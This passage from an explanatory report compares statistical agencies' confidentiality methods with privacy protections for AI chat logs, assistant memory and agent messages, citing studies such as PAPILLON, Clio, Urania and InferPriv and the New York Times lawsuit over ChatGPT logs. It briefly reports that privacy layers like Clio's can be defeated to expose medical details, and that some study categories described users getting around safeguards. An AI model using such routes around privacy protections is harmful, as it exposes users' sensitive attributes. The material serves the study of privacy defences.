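The researchers tried to break the loop at several points, using the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The table gives the share of attributes guessed correctly after 80 sessions, and two quality scores from 1 to 5. One of these scores, coherence, measures how well a reply fits what the user said in earlier sessions.

| Version | Attributes guessed | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
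| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory, no protection | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Block messages that state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Also block messages that hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Anonymise each user message | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Anonymise each summary before storing it | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Tell the assistant not to bring attributes up | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The two blocking methods were stricter than any real product could be, because they required the simulated user to rewrite a message until it passed, and the one that blocked hints had access to the user's true profile. Both anonymising methods used the original adversarial loop.

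The last remedy is a short instruction that the assistant may use what the user has asked for or preferred before, but must not state, assume or ask about any of the 24 attributes unless the user raises it in that session. This is the best compromise in the table, and a provider could adopt it today. The instruction did less well in one test with a stronger reader, the model Kimi K3, which guessed 58% of the attributes from the Qwen records, compared with 62% with unprotected memory and 53% without memory.

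The instruction stops the assistant from prompting users to reveal more, but users still reveal things unprompted, so the figure falls only to its level without memory. If a provider extended the instruction to health, the hospital worker would have to mention the tablets again in each session to get safe advice about meals.

### Long conversations and many conversations

Wang and colleagues found that exposure in single mental health conversations was not concentrated in the longer ones. This can be true even if risk grows over time, because the two studies varied different things. The mental health conversations had 6 to 34 user messages, all in one sitting and on one subject. The users of an assistant with memory sent about 380 messages each, on 80 different requests.

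The studies even agree that the amount of talk has little effect on how much is revealed. Sessions with memory were shorter and contained fewer of the user's words than sessions without it, but they revealed more.

The two studies also counted different things. Wang and colleagues' comparison with length counted every attribute for which the model found any evidence, whether or not it guessed correctly. In the memory study, the models attempted nearly all the attributes with or without memory, and memory mainly made their guesses more accurate. If further conversation mostly turns vague guesses into correct ones, a count of attempted guesses would barely change.

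Another difference is that Wang and colleagues compared conversations by different people. An open person may reveal more in eight messages than a guarded person does in thirty. Such differences would hide any tendency for each person to reveal more as they go on.

A study could settle this by following the same people through many conversations, some with memory and some without, and scoring a model's guesses against their true profiles after every message. If both findings hold, the number of attributes with any evidence should level off early in each conversation, while the share guessed correctly should keep rising from one conversation to the next.

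## Controlling access and checking what leaves

Statistical agencies hold some files that would become useless if masked enough to publish. In a file that links hospital records to jobs and home districts, for example, the details that identify people are often the ones researchers need. Agencies leave such files largely intact and control who can use them, where they can be used, and what users can take away.

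### Licences, research centres and output checks

Agencies offer restricted access in three main ways:

- **Licences.** The agency gives a researcher a lightly masked copy. The researcher signs a contract not to identify anyone or pass the file on.
- **Secure research centres.** The researcher works on a computer that the agency controls, in a guarded room or over a secure connection, and cannot copy anything from it.
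- **Remote execution.** The researcher never sees the records. They write a program, often test it on an invented file with the same columns, and send it to the agency, which runs it on the real data and returns the results.

Agency staff usually also check results from research centres and remote execution before the researcher receives them. A common rule of thumb in Europe requires every figure to be based on at least ten people, so a checker would stop a table that showed one porter with diabetes. Checkers can also block a harmless result by mistake, so some centres let researchers argue for an exception.

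These controls depend on the agency standing between the data and the reader. With conversations, several parties can take that position. Software on the user's device can stand between the user and the AI provider, the provider between its logs and outside researchers, and an assistant between the user and a restaurant.

### A local model that writes the query

In privacy-conscious delegation, a small model on the user's device handles the private text and consults a stronger remote model without showing it the original. For the hospital message, it could work like this:

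1. The local model writes a less revealing query, such as "How should night workers time their meals if they take medicine with food? Cover the common medicines."
2. The remote model answers that query.
3. The local model reads the answer alongside the original message and writes the final reply, keeping only the advice about the writer's own tablets.

In *PAPILLON*, Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) named the task and built a system for it. They tested the system on 237 real queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The queries included job applications, financial documents and quoted emails, and each contained about three private details, such as names and employers. A version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run locally wrote the prompts sent to GPT-4o-mini, which answered them. The researchers had first used software to search for the instructions that made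 the local model work best.

The table shows how often a judging model found the final answer at least as good as ChatGPT's original reply, and what share of the private details reached the remote model.

| Set-up | Good answers | Private details sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini reads the original query | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini reads the query with private details blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |
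| Local model answers alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |

PAPILLON clearly beat blanking out details, but it beat the local model working alone by only four percentage points. That gap is uncertain, because human raters agreed with the judging model on only about two thirds of the answers they compared. Someone who can run the local model could reasonably skip the remote one for ordinary questions and send nothing. Using the remote model makes more sense for questions the local model cannot answer well.

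Very small models did much worse. With the smallest version of Llama 3.2, only 58.0% of answers were good and 39.3% of the private details leaked. The local model also sometimes wrote the wrong query. When one user wanted an email rewritten, it sent the remote model a query about cheap ways to travel.

PAPILLON's measure counts only explicit details. The hospital message contains no names or employers, so the local model could send it unchanged and the measure would record no leak.

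### Rewarding a higher k

*Beyond Direct Identifiers*, from August 2026, tries to close this gap by also rewarding the local model when more people fit the rewritten query. It estimates that number, k, with a simplified version of BRANCH, and converts it into a score:

score = 100 × log₂(k) / log₂(400,000,000).

The maximum of 400 million is a rough estimate of the number of English speakers. Each doubling of k adds 3.5 points. A k of 150, as in the hospital example, scores about 25, and a k of 150 million scores about 95.

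The researchers collected 166 real queries in which people disclosed something about themselves, sometimes without any explicit identifier. They used these to find better instructions for six local models, then tested the models on PAPILLON's 237 queries. The table shows results for four of the models before and after the change in instructions.

| Local model | Good answers | Private details sent | k score |
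|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 54.2% → 67.4% | 29.1% → 11.0% | 94.7 → 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 74.7% → 82.8% | 24.9% → 35.8% | 96.0 → 94.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 47.5% → 64.8% | 54.4% → 63.0% | 95.5 → 94.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 83.4% → 79.7% | 35.1% → 66.5% | 93.7 → 89.4 |

Answers improved for five of the six models, but four models leaked more explicit details than before. The reward did not account for explicit details, which may explain the increase. The k scores changed little and fell for half the models.

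One possible reason is that many rewritten queries contained nothing the estimator could count, so it returned the full 400 million. The researchers have not measured how often this happened. If it happened often, the k score gave the models little to learn from, and the reward mostly favoured better answers.

An average can also hide the people at most risk. If 94% of queries scored 100 and the other 6% each described only 150 people, the average would still be 95.5.

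Nobody has calibrated the estimates of k against real population figures, either. Queries with more explicit details did receive lower estimates (a correlation of −0.40). The researchers acknowledge that this is only a sanity check, because the method multiplies by another fraction for each disclosure it finds and would show the same pattern even if the fractions were wrong.

### Summaries of chat logs

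Providers want to know what people use their assistants for, and they can find out without publishing or reading individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this and now calls Anthropic Insights. It has four layers of protection:

1. A model describes each conversation, for example by its topic, with instructions to leave out private information.
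2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again with instructions to leave out anything private.
4. Another model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

These layers resemble an agency's recoding, threshold rule and output check, but language models carry out most of the steps. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include facts about a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. They found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 conversations. They offer no mathematical guarantee, because it is hard to prove anything about free text that a model has written.

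Google's researchers designed a system that does have a guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy at each step that draws on the conversations:

1. Software turns each conversation into a list of numbers and finds the centres of the main groups, adding noise so that no single conversation has much influence on them.
2. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the size of each group, and skips any group whose noisy size is below a threshold.
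3. A model reads a sample of conversations from each group and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent.
4. A model writes the summary from those keywords, without seeing any conversation.

Urania's guarantee holds even if the models fail to follow their instructions. A model that badly misread the hospital worker's conversation could add at most five keywords to the counts, and the noise hides a change that small. In Clio, a similar mistake could put a private detail into the description, and a later layer would have to catch it. But Urania's summaries can be vague. The keywords "diabetes", "meals" and "night shift" do not show whether people are asking about tablets, recipes or their employer's canteen.

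Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately. If the hospital worker has 20 conversations about diabetes, an ε of 1 for each adds up to an ε of 20 for the worker. A provider could avoid this by using only one conversation from each user.

Google has since used Urania to study real requests to its Nano Banana image tool (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, 2026). Other methods now offer formal guarantees too, and *SHIP* (2026) compares Urania with several of them.

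### Outside researchers who never see a chat

In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders use its system in an arrangement very close to remote execution. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per study. The researchers received only the resulting categories and their sizes.

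The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, much as an agency's researchers test a program on a file of invented data. But WildChat conversations are more often casual or creative than those of Claude's users, so some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. Such errors are hard to spot when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a question about each user's attitude to running, where Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sitting down.

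Anthropic's staff reviewed every written category before releasing it. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study, including some that explained how users had got around safeguards. The company says its checks made the pilot slow and costly, which is also true of output checking at agencies.

Readers can still work out some hidden numbers from the published ones. If a group of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining conversation must be "high". Secondary suppression, which hides a second number so that the first can't be calculated, would prevent this. But Anthropic does not treat the recovered number as a harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That is reasonable when nobody knows whose conversations are in the group, but less so if a reader knows that a colleague's conversation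 is among them.

Anthropic also wrote an intruder scenario, based on the ICO's motivated intruder with access to the best AI models. It lists attribute disclosure as a harm, even when the data never states the attribute directly. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users in the results and failed, although they linked one category to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

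The audit is good evidence of protection against an outsider who has only the published results. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that Clio's layered protections can fail and reveal medical details from synthetic chats. They argue that Anthropic's scenario assumes too weak an attacker, especially now that outside researchers take part. Anthropic considers interference with its studies possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. The two sides disagree about how cautious the assumptions should be, and an audit based on those assumptions cannot settle that.

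### Twenty million conversations in a lawsuit

A court can order a provider to release the conversations themselves. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that they asked for 120 million chat logs in July 2025 and that OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample and proposed providing only the conversations relevant to the case.

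A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs in November 2025, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026), the magistrate judge relied on three safeguards: a sample instead of tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that restricts how the parties may use the data. Statistical agencies combine the same measures when they license a masked sample. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that OpenAI also said the plaintiffs could search the logs but not copy or print anything irrelevant. These restrictions are similar to the rules of a secure research centre.

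The safeguards protect less than they would in a survey. A survey usually samples people, but this sample consists of conversations. Suppose it includes one conversation in a thousand, chosen at random. Someone with 400 conversations then has a

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

chance that at least one is in it. The sample does make it harder to combine details from one person's different conversations, because few people would have many in it. But removing names would leave the hospital message as it is.

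The burden of proof was also reversed. An agency must satisfy itself that a file is safe before releasing it, whereas OpenAI had to show that disclosure would put its users' privacy at risk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that the magistrate judge said OpenAI had failed to show such a risk despite the safeguards. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, quotes OpenAI's objection that the users had "no opportunity to defend their information from disclosure".

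The parties then disputed how the logs were masked. In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI removed so much that the logs became "unusable", and that it already had other logs that were de-identified and searchable. OpenAI accuses the newspaper of invading its users' privacy. Whoever is right, the case shows the usual conflict between risk and utility. A tool that removes every name from a conversation also removes the names from any news article quoted in it, but the plaintiffs need the exact wording to prove copying.

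The sample has also grown. In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting in early November 2026 for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

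### What an assistant's messages give away

An assistant that writes to other people on a user's behalf has to check its own output. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five recent models do this.

They invented 10 people, each with 27 ordinary facts in the assistant's memory, such as hobbies, purchases and appointments. To these they added three records that pointed to one of 10 sensitive attributes:

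- health: type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome or gout
- religion: Judaism or Islam
- money: financial distress or low income.

The assistant then answered one of 10 routine messages, such as a request to confirm a hotel booking or a group dinner. Excluding implausible combinations, such as a pregnant man, left 950 test cases.

Some tasks cannot be done without mentioning a need. The researchers therefore used three models to classify whether each need in the memory was necessary for each task, and settled any disagreements themselves. They counted leaks only for the 98 of 100 attribute-task pairs where the task did not require mentioning any need stated in the sensitive records.

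For each case, the assistant wrote five replies. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played a curious recipient who saw the reply but not the memory, and made up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. An attribute leaked directly if at least one reply named it, and inferentially if the recipient guessed it from at least one reply.

In one case, a woman with diabetes was invited to a conference, and the assistant asked the hotel for vegetarian breakfasts and "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin". The request didn't mention diabetes, but the recipient's first guess was that she had it.

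### What the control group corrects

A recipient can also guess correctly without relying on the sensitive records. Some of the invented people avoid beef and lamb, for example, which might suggest a religion. The researchers therefore reran every task without the three sensitive records and subtracted the recipient's success rate in those runs as a baseline. In the conference example, the recipient guessed only a vegetarian diet when the diabetes records were missing, so those records caused the leak.

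This is the leave-one-out test applied to an assistant's memory. It does not account for a recipient who already knows something about the sender.

The researchers tested each model with an ordinary prompt and with one that also told it not to overshare sensitive information. The table gives the percentage of cases with a leak, meaning that at least one of the recipient's three guesses was correct.

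| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | 26.1 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 | 55.7 | 2.9 | 27.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 | 61.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 |

With the privacy prompt, the first three models almost never named the attribute, but the recipient could infer it in 16% to 25% of cases. The recipient's first guess was correct in 13% to 21% of cases. A check that searched replies for words like "diabetes" would therefore have missed nearly all the leaks from these models.

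The privacy prompt is still worth using. It reduced both kinds of leak for every model, and the share of replies that met all of a task's needs fell by at most about two percentage points. More reasoning helped less than the privacy prompt did. Under the ordinary prompt, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut direct leaks from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the recipient's first guess was still right in 35.4% of cases, down from 42.2%.

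Deleting the attribute's name from the memory did not help either. Under the privacy prompt, the recipient's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases when the records listed insulin and glucose monitors without the word "diabetes", and in 21.0% when most of the records included the word.

The test's leak rates may be higher than a user would see, for two reasons. A real assistant sends one reply rather than the test's five, so a single message would leak less often. The test also counts a helpful request as a leak if the task did not strictly require it, even though someone with diabetes may well want a refrigerator for their insulin. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine, and get the user's approval when a reply could still reveal something sensitive.

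Before sending the hospital worker's meal order to the restaurant, the assistant could write the message twice, once with access to what it remembers about the tablets and once without, and show the user any difference.

### Which inferences users accept

Asking for approval works only if people can judge what they are approving. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences. They chose about half of these themselves, and the researchers' software chose the rest because it scored them as the most sensitive.

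Most participants were more curious than upset. Comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those they found intrusive but expected.

Participants did not welcome every accurate inference. They rated 166 as accurate, but considered 23 of those not useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Other inferences made participants uncomfortable because they were wrong. In one case, the model had treated a detail from a job advertisement as a fact about the person who pasted it in.

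People's comfort depended most on who received the inference. It averaged 3.75 if the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act for the user. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the answers do not show how people would feel about the platform using inferences for advertising.

The participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, keep some accurate ones from being passed on, and have others expire once a task was over. Several wanted to approve each transfer to a third party. Monteiro and colleagues add that users need to see which messages led to an inference to judge whether it is reasonable. However, frequent approval requests could become tiring, and people may start accepting them without reading.

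The study's eighteen participants were all in the United States and knew AI well, so they cannot represent all users, and people who dislike being profiled may have avoided taking part. The inferences also came from the researchers' own software, so they may differ from those a provider would make.

### What the provider does with its own inferences

Output checks protect people from outsiders but not from the organisation that holds the data. The law bars a statistical agency from using people's answers against them, so an agency that knows a nurse has diabetes cannot use that to raise her insurance premium or sell her anything.

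An AI provider may use the same fact for several purposes. It needs the fact to give good advice. It might also estimate a user's age to protect children, which means inferring an attribute that many users never stated. Some providers now sell advertising too, and Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced personalised advertisements based on the context of conversations.

Advertising can disclose an attribute even if the provider never shares a message. Suppose an advertiser pays to reach people who probably have diabetes, and the provider shows its advertisement to the hospital worker. The advertiser never receives a list of viewers, but if the worker clicks on the advertisement and enters a name, the advertiser can infer that this person probably has diabetes. A checker who examined only the provider's reports to the advertiser would miss this disclosure, because those reports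 contain nothing but harmless totals.

Providers set limits for themselves. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic commits to looking only at broad patterns, never at an individual's behaviour. But a company can change such a commitment more easily than an agency can change the law, and the commitment may need exceptions. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam. Few users would object to the ban, but it targeted particular accounts, and statistical law would generally forbid an agency to take such action on the basis of survey answers.

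Outsiders also find it hard to check how a provider uses conversations internally, because they can't test its internal profiles for disclosure as they can an agency's published tables. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that reviewers at other companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has ruled on the claim.

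A law modelled on statistical agencies' confidentiality laws would have to let providers use facts about individuals, because an assistant needs them to answer. It could let a provider use the remark about tablets to give the advice the writer asked for, but forbid it to use the remark, or anything inferred from it, to choose advertisements or set prices. Data protection law already limits some secondary uses, especially of health data, but often allows them if the user consents. Statistical confidentiality is usually stricter, since it protects respondents without requiring them to read a policy or change a setting.
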